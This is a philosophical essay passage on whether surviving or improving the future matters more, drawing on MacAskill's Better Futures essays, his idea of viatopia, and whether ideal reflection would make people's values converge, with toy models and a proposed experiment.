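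The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that a safe world would produce a very good future by default. His *Better Futures* essays (2025), some written with Fin Moorhouse, separate the chance of surviving from how good the future is if we do survive. Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve only 10 per cent of the value we could. Removing the risk of extinction would add $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ of the possible value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, 36 times as much. The figures are illustrative, and they make sense only if there is some scale on which a future can have 10 per cent of the possible value. If that scale depends on people's values, we still have to decide whose values set it.

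MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect most people to converge on the right view of what is best and be motivated to act on it. They have somewhat more hope that people could reach the best future through compromise. If some people want wilderness and others want cities, they may be able to divide the space so that each side gets nearly everything it wants. This could work for today's residents and developers, who can negotiate over the coast, but later generations cannot make or refuse an offer, so any bargain would exclude them.

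In his writing from 2025 and 2026, MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state of society from which people could steer towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. This combines idealised values with open options. A planner can aim for viatopia without knowing whether the wild coast is best, but she needs to know which decisions would leave people able to find out and act on the answer. That requires a view about what makes people good at finding out. If she thinks open debate improves values, she will want a very different society from someone who thinks it weakens inherited wisdom.

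### Would reflection lead to the same place?

Idealised values remove the choice between present and future values only if reflection leads both to the same result. Let $R(V)$ be the values that people who start with $V$ would reach after ideal reflection. If

$$R(V_0) = R(V_F)$$

for every possible future $F$, it makes no difference where the planner starts. If not, she has to choose between $R(V_0)$ and $R(V_F)$, and both the charge of arrogance and the problem of self-endorsing futures return.

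Whether people's values converge depends on how reflection changes them. Suppose we score how much people care about wildness from 0 to 10, and each year of reflection moves a person's score halfway to 7. Two people who start at 2 and 9 will be at 4.5 and 8 after a year, then at 5.75 and 7.5, and the gap will keep halving each year. Now suppose each year of reflection moves a person's score halfway to 2 or 8, whichever is nearer. Two people who start at 4.5 and 5.5 will be at 3.25 and 6.75 after a year and will end up nearly 6 points apart, even if both reason carefully and learn the same facts.

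Moral realists have some reason to expect values to converge, because moral truths could lead people to the same views, as evidence has led astronomers to agree about the planets. People who deny that there are moral truths need another cause for convergence, such as a shared human psychology. David Lewis hoped for something like this. Strimling's research on moral arguments gives his hope a little support, but the growing differences between countries' values count against it.

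Professional philosophers spend their careers reflecting on what is good, and they have not converged. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, support was divided fairly evenly between the three main kinds of ethical theory, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties, or by the character they express. This is only weak evidence that they would still disagree if they had unlimited time to reflect. Each has had only a few decades, their profession rewards disagreement, and people with different theories can still agree that cruelty is wrong.

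An experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, published in 2015, is more troubling. They found that the order in which philosophers read certain moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's, even when the researchers encouraged them to reflect before answering. If the order of the dilemmas can still influence experts after reflection, upbringing may well do so too.

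Researchers could test convergence more directly with people whose values start far apart. They might recruit several groups from a town on a wild coast and several from a town on a built-up one. Each group would get the same facts, hear the arguments in a different order, and discuss the two ways of life for a year, with long visits to the other town. The groups should not meet, because people who talk together may agree merely to be polite. If reflection draws everyone towards the same values, the gap between the towns should keep shrinking and the order of the arguments should matter less over time. If groups from the same town end up far apart, there is no single set of idealised values even for one starting point.

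The gap could also narrow because the groups converged on the staff's opinions, if the same staff chose the facts and led every discussion. The researchers would need to repeat the study with organisers who held different values and with participants from more than one culture. Even then, they would have tested only people alive today. A future person whose schools had taught her from childhood to love a ruined harbour might start further from agreement than any participant they could recruit.

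A planner may not need complete convergence. As with a range of forecasts, she could reject a plan that reflective people from every background ranked last, even if they still disagreed about houses and dunes.
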